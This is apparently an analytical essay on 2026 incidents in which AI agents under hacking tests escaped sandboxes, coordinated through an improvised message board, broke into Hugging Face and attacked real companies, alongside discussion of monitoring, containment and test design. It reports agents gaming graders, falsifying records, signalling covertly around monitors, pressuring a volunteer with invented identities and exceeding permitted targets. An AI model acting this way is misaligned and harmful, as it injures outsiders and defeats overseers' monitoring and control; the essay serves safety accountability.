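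OpenAI made one such correction on 5 and 6 July. It took the compromised package service offline, removed the shared login from new work, blocked the routes that the agents had used and told JFrog about the flaw. No outsider had forced it to act, which supports the view that OpenAI fixes what it notices. But it closed only the holes it had found, kept a service that connected the agents to the internet, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Two weeks later, once it knew about Hugging Face, it removed that service. It also required small virtual machines throughout that research environment. Bhardwaj had recommended them on 1 July as the best kind of sandbox.

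In those two weeks, OpenAI also learned that its first repair had failed and that its agents had attacked another company. Either discovery would justify a more drastic response, so the contrast is at most weak evidence that exposure prompted it.

Anthropic is a better example because it twice slowed itself down before any scandal made that necessary. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. That effort began in early April, before the July incidents, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs by early summer. Anthropic also froze changes to its training environments for about a month that spring, after reward hacking and faulty tasks had begun to appear faster than it could fix them.

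Even so, the April effort mainly protected systems whose failure would have hurt Anthropic itself. The company had concluded that its new Mythos model was a target for well-resourced attackers, and it tightened access to the systems holding its models and its customers' data. "What this work missed was evaluations," Anthropic writes, especially those run by outside testers. The incentive view predicts roughly this pattern, with strong protection for the company's own property and weaker protection for third parties. One would also expect it from a security team that was focused on attackers breaking in rather than on models escaping.

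### Why the monitors were not running

The same question applies even more to OpenAI's monitors, because the company had already built them. OpenAI says it had focused its monitoring on agents that write code inside the company rather than on research work. The anonymous employee told Booth that models under evaluation ran on a separate system, which OpenAI didn't monitor by default.

The claim that monitoring would have given more than a day's warning applies to the version of its monitoring that OpenAI was running in August, not the one it had before July. While investigating the incident, the company improved its monitors' ability to spot the kinds of behaviour involved. If the August version included those improvements, OpenAI was testing it on a case it had already studied, and the older version might have done worse. A warning also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June staff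 looked into an alert and let the test continue.

The gap could plausibly have been an oversight. Coding agents work on the company's own software, so they were an obvious place to start monitoring. The hacking tests ran in a sandbox that OpenAI had checked, which made monitoring them look less urgent. The phrase "by default" also suggests that nobody deliberately left this particular test unmonitored. Anthropic had a similar gap. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

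On the other hand, it is strange to forget about monitoring in a test that asks a model to hack with its usual safeguards off. Zack Korman, who runs a company that oversees AI agents, told Booth that failing to watch such a test closely was "irresponsible", because even people who are confident in a barrier should allow for being wrong. Korman has an interest in selling that kind of oversight, but the argument is sound. A default also reflects what a company decided to do first, and OpenAI covered its own code before it covered tests that could harm outsiders.

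Two employees emailed executives about poor monitoring during tests months before the break-in, which makes it harder to call the gap an oversight. If the emails covered the system that ran the hacking tests, then by July the missing monitors reflected OpenAI's priorities, whatever the original reason for the gap. If the employees were worried about other tests, the executives may still not have known about this gap. OpenAI could clear up much of the uncertainty by publishing the emails, along with any plan it had to extend its monitors to evaluations and a list of the work it had scheduled first.

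## Whether useful tests require weaker containment

Weak containment may also have a technical explanation. Some people in the industry think a realistic test of hacking must give the model more freedom than a sealed environment allows. If they are right, weak containment need not result from greed or carelessness.

People who argue this way often treat three separate changes to a test as one. Testers switch off production safeguards so that the model doesn't refuse. They give the model tools, and sometimes a network connection. They may also loosen the outer barrier, the part of containment that keeps the model off other people's computers. In the carmaker's test, fuel has to reach the track through a carefully designed gate, but the test doesn't need a gap in the crash barrier.

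### Why testers switch off safeguards

When a model refuses to hack, testers can't tell whether it could. Suppose one model refuses 95% of hacking tasks and solves 60% of the rest, while another attempts every task and solves 3%. Both score 3% overall, but the first would be far more dangerous if someone bypassed its refusals. Testers can discover this difference only by removing the refusals first.

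Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, found something similar in real models. They asked models weapons-related chemistry questions harmless enough not to set off safety filters, then rewrote them as requests a would-be weapon maker might send. OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied with fewer than 15% of the dangerous requests. On the harmless questions, though, o1 scored at least 70%, Claude 55% and Gemini 45%. Anyone who saw only the refusals would have thought the three models about equally safe.

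The difference matters because refusals can fail. Users trick models into complying, and someone who stole a model could retrain it to stop refusing. Bowen and colleagues therefore want developers to test models both with and without safeguards, since testing only without safeguards can't show whether the safeguards work.

Their own experiment left every safeguard on, which is possible when a quiz can measure the dangerous knowledge. Hacking ability is harder to measure with safeguards on, because they are designed to block working attacks. OpenAI reports that its customer safeguards would have flagged the agents' answers in ExploitGym, the hacking test that led to the July break-in. With those safeguards on, the test would mostly have measured the company's classifiers instead of the agents' hacking ability.

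A model can still refuse requests after its classifiers are switched off. To prevent this, a developer can supply a "helpful-only" version with some guardrails removed. OpenAI gave such versions to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, for work on biological misuse.

The elicitation argument justifies removing whatever stops a model from attacking the test's target, but not removing an instruction to leave everybody else alone. Anthropic now asks outside testers to list the permitted targets, actions and networks in every prompt. It wants them to phrase the limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than as statements of fact ("You do not have internet access"), which may be false. Such an order doesn't weaken the test unless it also makes the model hold back against the permitted target.

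### What happened under production instructions

Switching off safeguards also puts more strain on containment. As Schneier points out in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), nothing was left to stop OpenAI's models from trying to break out of the sandbox. A sandbox strong enough for the customer version, which seldom tries to break out, may not contain a model that keeps trying.

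After the break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. Some runs used the short, generic instructions that OpenAI gives research models in tests. Others used the production instructions and supporting software of its coding agent, Codex, which encourage a model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, the production set-up could reduce the rate of attacks to less than 1% of the rate with the generic instructions.

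That is a large effect for a few paragraphs of instructions and some software. It suggests that much of the danger in July came from testing the models in such a bare set-up. But developers run these tests thousands of times, so even a hundredfold reduction could leave some attacks. If a model attacked outside systems in 2% of 10,000 runs, the reduction would cut the number of attacks from 200 to two. In July, agents passed on what they learned, so even two attacks could have been enough to cause trouble.

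The experiment compared instructions and supporting software without isolating the classifiers that block hacking, so it isn't evidence that switching off those classifiers made the models a hundred times more dangerous. OpenAI also tested its "auto-review" system, in which another model checks risky actions before they happen, on records of the Hugging Face break-in. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Unlike a classifier that blocks all hacking, a reviewer that blocked only actions outside the test's scope could stay on during a hacking test.

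Another limitation is that the hundredfold figure measures a model's tendencies rather than its capabilities. A model that attacks outsiders much less often may be just as capable of attacking them, and someone who stole the model could remove the instructions.

It also doesn't settle whether testers could use the production instructions in a hacking test. Suppose a model honestly solves 300 tasks under the short instructions. If it still solves 300 under the production ones, testers can use those without losing anything. If it solves 30, the production instructions have made it hold back against the permitted target too, and the score badly understates its ability. OpenAI could check by running ExploitGym with each set of instructions and counting the honest solutions. That would take less work than most of what the company has done since July.

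### Whether tests need the live internet

Some jobs in OpenAI's research environment needed a web browser, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not supposed to have direct internet access. The need for a realistic test therefore doesn't explain how they got online.

Some testers, however, want models online. In Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), Dan Lahav, chief executive of the testing company Irregular, argues that testers who want to measure a model's abilities must get it "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". A human attacker can read manuals, look up published flaws and download tools. A model that can't do these things may score too low, and its developer may then release it with safeguards that are too weak. Lahav and others have suggested controlled access for certain models rather than an open connection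 for all of them.

Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, took the same side, saying that models are already being tested on the internet, intentionally or not, and that "the damage is done". His argument is weaker, because past damage is little reason to risk more.

Irregular has an interest in the answer, as TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) notes. Its own misconfigurations let models reach the internet during some evaluations, and those lapses would look less serious if the industry accepted internet access as a normal part of testing. Lahav may still be right, but most of the people who would bear the risk of a more realistic test are not Irregular's customers, so the decision shouldn't rest on Irregular's opinion alone.

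Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI takes the opposite view. According to the design company ZURB, Biderman called for serious isolation and air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside world. Biderman also expects companies won't pay for this "until they're forced to". Security researchers who study computer viruses have isolated their sandboxes for a generation, and Biderman is asking AI developers to do the same.

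AISI had, in effect, already tried Lahav's approach. In a July 2026 test described in its *Incident Report*, AISI gave models open internet access and switched off their developers' hacking classifiers to match what a capable human attacker could do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm, but it conceded that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

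AISI has no model to launch and no competitors, so its decision to allow internet access is some evidence that testers weaken containment because they sincerely believe that measurement requires it. It is weaker evidence that they are right. One purpose of the connection was to let agents download tools, and AISI could perhaps have put the tools inside the sandbox instead. AISI also had finer network controls on all its other evaluations. It admits that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Its testers must now justify internet access each time they want it.

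Live internet access can also make a measurement worse, because the model can search for the answers, as OpenAI's agents did. A tester who wants realism then has to work out which successes came from skill rather than from looking up the answers.

### Substitutes for the live internet

In October 2026 OpenAI mostly agreed with Biderman. *OpenAI Built a Giant Fake Internet for Its Agents to Use* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the company's new view that "the responsible approach" is to train its most advanced models without internet access. Anthropic had made a similar change to its evaluations. OpenAI still wanted to train on web tasks, because its models need practice at finding information and using websites, and without that practice their training would be less like the work customers give them. So the company built what it calls an "offline world", a large collection of saved web pages that models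 can search and browse.

For a hacking test, saved pages would provide much of what Lahav wants. A model could read the manuals and the lists of known flaws that a human attacker would read. It couldn't attack a website through a saved copy, or respond to changes made after OpenAI saved the page. Pearl counts the loss of realism as a drawback of the new arrangement, and it probably is one, though nobody has published a comparison of hacking scores with saved and live pages.

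heise online's *OpenAI stellt seine neue Trainingsumgebung vor* (2026) points out that OpenAI's "offline worlds" are not actually offline. OpenAI says a complete air gap "isn't currently feasible" because it needs outside connections to run and monitor its experiments. That objection is about running a laboratory, not about whether a model would perform differently behind an air gap. OpenAI might be able to build a smaller, separate cluster for its hacking tests alone, which would be expensive and inconvenient for staff but would leave its other research connected.

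Saved pages also protect outsiders only as well as the barrier around them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack its new defences. Pearl reports that these agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI also found that agents on supposedly separate tasks could signal to each other through shared hardware. When the company began watching for that, the agents used shared storage instead. Discovering these weaknesses in a deliberate exercise is much better than hearing about them from Hugging Face, but the results don't inspire much confidence in any single barrier.

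Developers can instead allow connections only to approved destinations. OpenAI's plan after the break-in included a short list of these. High-risk work may use only the saved web, and other research may fetch live pages if staff approve the particular case. But an approved destination may have flaws of its own, as did the approved package service that the agents exploited in July.

Testers can avoid putting outsiders at risk by using simulated targets. AISI runs its hacking tests on "cyber ranges", artificial networks that imitate real ones. Anthropic went further in an experiment on reward hacking. It deliberately trained a model on tasks that the model could cheat at, then used another language model to make up the result of every action in the test. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to other organisations. Testers can therefore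 learn something about a model's willingness to attack outsiders without using a live network, but not whether an attack would work, because the language model playing the target has no real software to break.

Another drawback of simulation is that a model may stop believing its actions can have real victims. Anthropic suspects that this contributed to its models' three break-ins, because their instructions had told them that they had no internet access. In one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website. A tester who tells a model that its environment is simulated needs to be very sure that the model can't reach real systems.

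Good artificial targets also cost money. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test built on serious, unpublished flaws. To do this responsibly, his team would have to buy the flaws in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Each would cost $50,000 to $100,000, so twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. One leading AI company dismissed the problem and told Canal that its model could use the open internet as an "exploit finder". This is a clear example of a developer preferring a cheap open test to an expensive closed one, though it rests on Canal's account alone and he didn't name the company.

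Staged access means starting with a closed test and opening it gradually. It appeals because some behaviour appears only when a model has fewer restrictions. OpenAI wrote in July that its earlier models stopped when they hit the limits of a sandbox, while a new model built for long tasks often kept trying. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that monitored use inside the company exposed behaviour that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused the model and later restored limited access.

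But staff discovered that behaviour after giving the model more freedom, so staged access helps only if they can stop a model quickly. Anthropic's rule for outside testers is that hacking tests should run without internet by default, but it will consider an exception if the testers can reliably detect and halt a model that goes beyond its permitted scope. AISI's July test would have failed that condition, because the agents' unauthorised activity began on 25 July and the alert came on 28 July. Staff shut everything down within an hour of the alert.

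### When containment and measurement really conflict

Most of the apparent conflicts disappear if the developer spends enough. Testers can stock a sandbox with software packages in advance, save the web pages a model might need, buy or build realistic targets, and keep a separate cluster for dangerous work. This all takes money and staff, and some of it takes months. OpenAI restored "a more limited and secure path" for running code fairly quickly after the break-in, so at least part of its research could continue under tighter controls. A developer that wants a result by a release date may see those months as a technical obstacle, when it is actually choosing whether to delay the release or weaken containment.

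Impossible tasks look like a harder problem. In OpenAI's evaluations, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board they had improvised. A test of a model's maximum capability needs some tasks that no model has solved yet, or it won't register progress, but it doesn't need impossible ones. ExploitGym's creators had said that some of its tasks might be impossible. Finding out which ones are takes expert labour, so this too is largely a matter of money and time.

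Limiting how long a model can think, by contrast, makes a test safer but less informative. To find the limits of its models' ability, OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its customers' versions can. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the message board. Spending more can make the sandbox better able to withstand the probing, but it can't remove the trade-off.

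Spending more on containment may eventually not be enough to make full tests safe. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that it is hard to build a secure box for "a thing that is much smarter than you". If a model could defeat any barrier its developer knows how to build, measuring its full hacking ability would be unsafe. The developer would have to use a weaker test, or leave the model unmeasured and treat it as dangerous.

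Containment still conflicts with useful testing when the ability being tested also depends on how the outside world responds. For example, testing whether a model can persuade a software volunteer to accept malicious code requires real people, not just saved web pages. Developers could recruit people who agree to take part, much as companies hire human hackers to attack their own systems and staff, but this would be slow and make the test somewhat artificial. Only a test on strangers who hadn't agreed to take part would need the open internet, and developers have no right to run one.

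## What OpenAI knew and decided between May and July 2026

A hacking test may need to give a model a lot of freedom, but people can still stop the test when the model abuses that freedom. OpenAI's staff had several chances to do so before the Hugging Face break-in, the first more than six weeks earlier. The company has published a detailed account of what its agents did in that time but has explained very little of what its employees were thinking.

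The table is based mainly on OpenAI's technical report. The dates when OpenAI launched extra agents come from the investigation by two METR researchers and Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist. The "message board" was the package service, where agents left notes for each other.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving each other notes during training runs | No known response |
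| About 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the package service during a hacking test | Responders traced an alert to the test, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Knocked out the package service through heavy use | Opened a security incident, found the takeover, and repaired and rebuilt the service |
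| 7 July | | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 8–10 July | Got back online and set up a new message board | Launched more agents on 10 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Launched more agents on 11 July and did not detect the break-in |
| 17 July | | Asked Hugging Face, which had announced a break-in, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Took over an OpenAI research cluster | Responded to an alert, stopped the test, and connected it to Hugging Face |

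### How training rewarded workarounds

The agents developed their habits in training, before the July hacking tests. Willison suspected in early August that this was key to understanding what went wrong, and OpenAI's later findings support his suspicion.

OpenAI was training the models by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful ones. If the grader checks only the result, a workaround scores as high as an honest solution.

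Broken tasks make this worse. Suppose a model attempts a task 100 times and succeeds once through a workaround. If the task works properly, the model might also succeed honestly 40 times, so training mostly reinforces honest work. If the task is broken and no honest attempt can succeed, training reinforces only the workaround.

Some training methods also give more weight to rare successes. A common formula subtracts the task's average score from an attempt's score and divides the result by the standard deviation. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, the workaround gets a weight of about 1.2 in the working task and about 10 in the broken one. OpenAI doesn't name its formula in the technical report, so it may have avoided this effect. But even without the extra weight, rewarding a success on a broken task teaches the model to use the workaround.

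OpenAI found real cases of this when it looked back through its training runs. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a mock social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent explored the computer, took full control of it and changed the time directly, and the grader rewarded it. Another agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but found a way to copy the original. OpenAI quotes the agent questioning whether this was allowed: "allowed? We just need solve. Fine." The grader rewarded the copying too.

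During one training run that contributed to the internal-only model, agents became more likely to probe systems outside their task, especially when their proper tools didn't work. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but the rate of the more serious kind, in which agents shared data, rose sharply. OpenAI had deliberately trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

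OpenAI discovered these trends only after the break-in. Nothing in its two accounts shows that staff had noticed them in May or June. The company also points out that its training runs are too large for it to repair every faulty task, and that people sometimes want an agent to take a clever shortcut. These difficulties are real, but a developer can slow down to deal with them, as Anthropic did that spring.

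### Reports of earlier warnings

Someone may have warned OpenAI that its training was dangerous before it made its later decisions, which would make those decisions look much worse. OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race* summarises a July press report of such a warning, apparently the Financial Times article that The Stack cited. The reporters spoke to more than half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter, some of whom said the warning came after earlier tests showed that models could escape and attempt real damage. According to these people, OpenAI was using increasingly aggressive training methods in its race with Anthropic to build the best hacking models.

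The summary doesn't identify who gave the warning, who received it or when. The New York Times story that Business Standard carried describes a different warning, about poor monitoring during tests. Combining the two reports would imply that there are documented emails about dangerous training, which neither newspaper has reported.

Other established outlets confirm the danger but do not confirm the warning about it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* calls the training problem the "most uncomfortable finding" in the technical report. Both articles rely on OpenAI's own account. 杨 reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and frequent critic of the company, told the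 Times that careless training had made the models prone to dangerous actions, but he said this after the incident.

The claim that OpenAI had a warning about its training therefore depends on unnamed people in one press report. It is believable, especially since the same report describes testing and security staff as unsurprised by the escape. But it doesn't establish what the employees who handled the alerts in June and July knew.

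### The sighting in late May

The internal team that saw the message board in late May probably had the best chance to change what happened later. OpenAI was still training the internal-only model then, and it writes that the agents that built the July message board had trained while the first board and the internet connection were available. Closing both in May would have stopped the model from learning to use them. That might not have changed what happened later, because OpenAI also found agents in other training runs improvising ways to communicate.

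The team may not have known everything its agents had already done. On 26 May, more than six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, agents in a separate OpenAI research job used login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. They created a repository on the platform and set up a relay there to reach other websites. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this with the July attack, and nothing in its report indicates that anyone noticed at the time.

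Stopping the training runs would have left many computers idle and delayed the research, but telling the security team would have taken only a few minutes. Incentives therefore don't easily explain why the team apparently didn't do so, unless its members feared that someone would interrupt their work. That is possible, but no evidence for it has come out.

More likely, they didn't think they had seen anything very important. People who regularly see a problem and usually fix it tend to treat the next case as routine. OpenAI writes that it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. The anonymous employee who spoke to Booth said much the same about escapes: "Models have broken out of sandboxes before, and we always try to patch them."

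This excuse is more convincing for the message board than for the internet access. Agents leaving notes in a package service was a strange new behaviour, and its significance was easy to miss. But staff didn't need to understand how agents collaborate to recognise unauthorised internet access as a problem. A clear duty to report such cases would have left less to the team's judgment. In August, OpenAI was still developing a framework for which model behaviours staff must escalate, which suggests it had put too little work into its reporting system before the break-in.

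### The alert of 27 June

Security staff saw the same message board a month later. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted them that something was scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move around the network. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the test "was not required".

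The responders correctly worked out where the scanning came from and much of how it was happening, so they didn't miss this warning sign, although Axios writes that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". They apparently did miss a more serious underlying problem, which was that agents in the test had gained administrator control of the package service the evening before. OpenAI reports finding evidence of this only in July.

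OpenAI gave no reason for the on-call advice in its two published accounts. METR and Redwood gave none either, because they investigated the agents' behaviour rather than the staff's decisions. Any explanation is therefore partly a guess.

The responders' job was to look for intruders, and they had learned that the suspicious activity came from OpenAI's own agents, in a test that told those agents to hack. The test had given each agent a particular program to attack, and OpenAI's research network wasn't one of the targets. But the responders could easily have mistaken the instruction to hack for an innocent explanation of the alarm.

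The on-call staff might also have been following a rule. The phrase "not required" sounds as if they were considering whether a policy obliged them to stop the test, rather than whether stopping was wise. After the break-in, OpenAI promised to specify more clearly who can stop a run, so the staff may not have been sure they had the authority.

Stopping the test could have wasted a lot of computing, because some agents were reasoning for a very long time. But at least one agent in that test was running on the internal-only model, which OpenAI had no plans to release. The release dates that executives reportedly gave as their reason for continuing to test would matter less for such a model, although the company may have been testing others at the same time. An on-call engineer also gains little personally from a finished test, except perhaps by avoiding an argument with the researchers running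 it.

I think a misunderstanding is the most likely explanation, though not by a wide margin. The on-call notes could probably settle the question. If the staff wrote that the scanning was normal for a hacking test, they misread the danger. Notes about lost results would be the best evidence yet for the incentive view.

The advice left the agents in control of the package service for another week. Stopping the test in June might not have saved Hugging Face, because staff might have found the takeover, repaired the service and restarted the test a few days later, as they did in July. The Next Web claims in its headline that stopping the test would have saved Hugging Face, but OpenAI wrote only that early signals could have led to an earlier response.

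### The restart of 7 July

By 5 July, OpenAI's responders knew that someone had gained administrator control of the package service. They had found unauthorised accounts and changes to its settings. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know the message board existed.

The late May sighting could have gone unshared between researchers and security staff, who work on different things. The June finding is harder to explain that way, because the people who made it were responding to a security alert. Eight days later, their own leaders apparently hadn't heard about it or hadn't taken it in. Poor communication is the best-supported explanation for this part of the episode. It hardly fits the incentive view, because OpenAI gained nothing by keeping its incident leaders ignorant.

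Gaps in the responders' knowledge affected the repair. OpenAI removed the message board only by accident, when it rebuilt the package service for other reasons. The responders' deliberate repairs were roughly what a security team would do after a human break-in. But a company wouldn't give a human intruder access again, whereas OpenAI was about to restart its tests with the same internal-only model, which still had the habits it had learned in training.

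At first the repair seemed to work. OpenAI's logs show three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service on 6 July. The hacking tests resumed the next day, and agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

OpenAI had options other than cancelling the tests or restarting them at full size. It could have left out the tasks that no model had solved, or switched on the monitors it already used elsewhere. Connecting those monitors to a different system might have taken a few days of engineering. It could also have started with a few agents, although a trial that small might have missed the problem, because the agents learned the way out partly from each other. Greenblatt and the METR researchers report that OpenAI instead launched tens of thousands of agents in the new experiments.

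The incentive view fits the restart better than it fits the June advice. About two days after discovering that its agents had taken over a shared service, OpenAI let more agents use the service without having worked out why the takeover had happened. A company with no interest in speed would probably have waited. But haste and misunderstanding can go together, because people in a hurry ask fewer questions. Leaders who had never heard of the message board also wouldn't have known which questions to ask.

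Nobody has said publicly who approved the restart. According to 杨, OpenAI employees told the Times that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. That is a reason to ask Brockman and Stuckey about 7 July, but it isn't evidence that either of them handled it.

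### Unsolved tasks and the attack on Hugging Face

Each ExploitGym task gives an agent software with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. But some flaws can't be exploited this way, so an agent given one of these tasks has no honest way to succeed.

Of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved, some of which may just have been very hard. The other 7% were among the 700 that at least one model had solved, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

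Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) takes this as a sign that the agents were highly motivated to solve the hardest tasks. Another, simpler reason is that an agent with an impossible task has more time to look around and find the message board, because it can't finish and stop. Either way, removing the unsolved tasks would have removed most of what the agents were talking about.

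According to Greenblatt and the METR researchers, the agents attacked Hugging Face primarily to learn how the grader worked, so that they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the grader would also check whether they had obtained the flag honestly. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so they had nothing to gain from the attack.

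About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, but of the 533 that the investigators followed on the board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined in.

OpenAI unknowingly supplied many of the recruits. Far more agents joined the board after the company launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the attack, so the launch that day, though it looks terrible in hindsight, is little evidence of whether the company would knowingly have accepted the danger.

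OpenAI could have found out what the agents were doing by reading their written reasoning. One agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. Others refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". The agents made some effort to fool the automatic grader, and a few falsified parts of their own records, but they described this openly in their reasoning.

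OpenAI's staff didn't stop the attack, either. It faded on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators had identified. The investigators don't know why so many ended at once.

OpenAI describes the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", made up of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The combination may well have been unexpected, but before 7 July somebody at OpenAI knew about each part or could easily have found out. ExploitGym's creators had warned of impossible tasks, OpenAI had made the model persistent on purpose, and a research team and the June responders had both seen the message board. It seems that nobody connected these facts.

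### The shutdown of 19 July

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI asked the company, as an ordinary customer, whether its data was affected. OpenAI didn't yet suspect its own agents.

An alert about unusual account activity went off at OpenAI at 12:03 on 19 July, but responders did not begin stopping the hacking tests until 17:37. At 14:43, agents gained access to 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. About an hour later, they broke out of their isolated environment, and they then took over the research cluster. With the 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted later, responders would probably have prevented most of this.

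Even so, they acted much more decisively than the on-call staff had on 27 June, although both alerts led back to the same test. The incentive view attributes this to the agents threatening OpenAI's own systems this time. But the evidence was also far more alarming, and it came two weeks after the package service had failed. Fear of public embarrassment can't explain the first step, because OpenAI began stopping the tests the day before it linked them to Hugging Face.

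OpenAI took its most disruptive measures after it had made that connection. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym completely, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal-only model and models derived from it. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using that family of models was shut down, but six days later they found another version still running. OpenAI had strong reason to shut the models down by then, so the delay suggests that it had lost track of that version.

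## Incidents at other developers and test providers

OpenAI's record alone can't show whether AI companies in general let containment slip to keep their tests running. By late September 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had also reported that models under test had acted against real people or organisations. Much of this apparent industry-wide pattern comes from a single testing company, Irregular, which also had an incident with OpenAI's models.

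### The open connection at Irregular

Irregular builds hacking exercises for AI developers and helps run them. In a typical exercise, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The testers told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Several models then found real systems online and broke into them.

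*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems and that a Meta model hacked an outside service. According to OpenAI (2026), one of its models attacked a real website whose name happened to match the fictional target's, then used login details it had found to operate the site. An Anthropic model made the same mistake over a name, so the two companies may have been using the same exercise.

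Irregular has confirmed that the breaches at all four companies were part of one issue, which makes them much weaker evidence than four separate failures would be. Suppose anyone who builds a test environment has a one in ten chance of leaving it open in a given year. If four developers each built their own, the chance that all four would be left open would be one in 10,000, compared with one in ten if they all used the same supplier.

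The Irregular case is weak support for OpenAI's defence that every major lab has identified the same challenge, because it involved one supplier's open connection rather than the failure of a well-built barrier. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction noting that, according to Anthropic, its models did not "escape". The agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, broke through a working barrier.

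Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, may be a separate case. Morris mentions in *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model used a sandbox leak to reach GitHub, a code-sharing site, but gives too little detail to judge whether the leak was a mistake or a choice.

### Who should have checked

Irregular built the environment, so it had the first chance to notice the open connection. But the developers supplied the models and agreed to run them without production safeguards, so they had good reason to check the connection too. Anthropic promises in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

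Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, but also writes that neither company knew the connection was open. Perhaps each thought the other was supposed to close it, but neither has explained the misunderstanding.

Someone could have checked for internet access before each test with little effort, by trying to load a public web page from inside the environment. Anthropic concedes that checking the connections beforehand, watching the tests live, or reading the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Anyone watching live would have had plenty of time to intervene, because the runs in which Anthropic's models attacked outsiders each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

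Sharing a testing company may have made developers less careful. A developer that knows three rivals use the same company can easily assume that one of them has checked the network settings. OpenAI announced in August that it would review how it agrees on isolation, monitoring and stopping conditions with outside testers, which suggests that its earlier arrangements were loose.

The mistake also went unnoticed for six months. Constantin dates the incidents to May, but Anthropic later found one from January. Morris cites a person familiar with Irregular who described its environments as under continuous review with outside advice. If so, the reviewers missed an open connection in January and again in the spring, and nobody caught it until late July. That delay points to too little checking by Irregular and at least one of its customers.

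Misconfigurations occurred at Anthropic as well as at Irregular. When Anthropic searched its own recent evaluations in August, it found several sandbox misconfigurations that its models had used. None had led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

### What Anthropic found in its records

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. It found signs of internet access that day and stopped all its hacking evaluations. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff had let a test continue despite evidence that was at least as worrying. But this comparison makes Anthropic look better than it should, because by late July the whole industry knew what such signs could mean.

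The search covered 141,006 test runs and turned up three incidents, which involved six runs:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company that shared its fictional target's name, in four separate runs. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and Anthropic added in September that the model had deleted records. It recognised each time that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from it to get further into that company's systems.
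- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.

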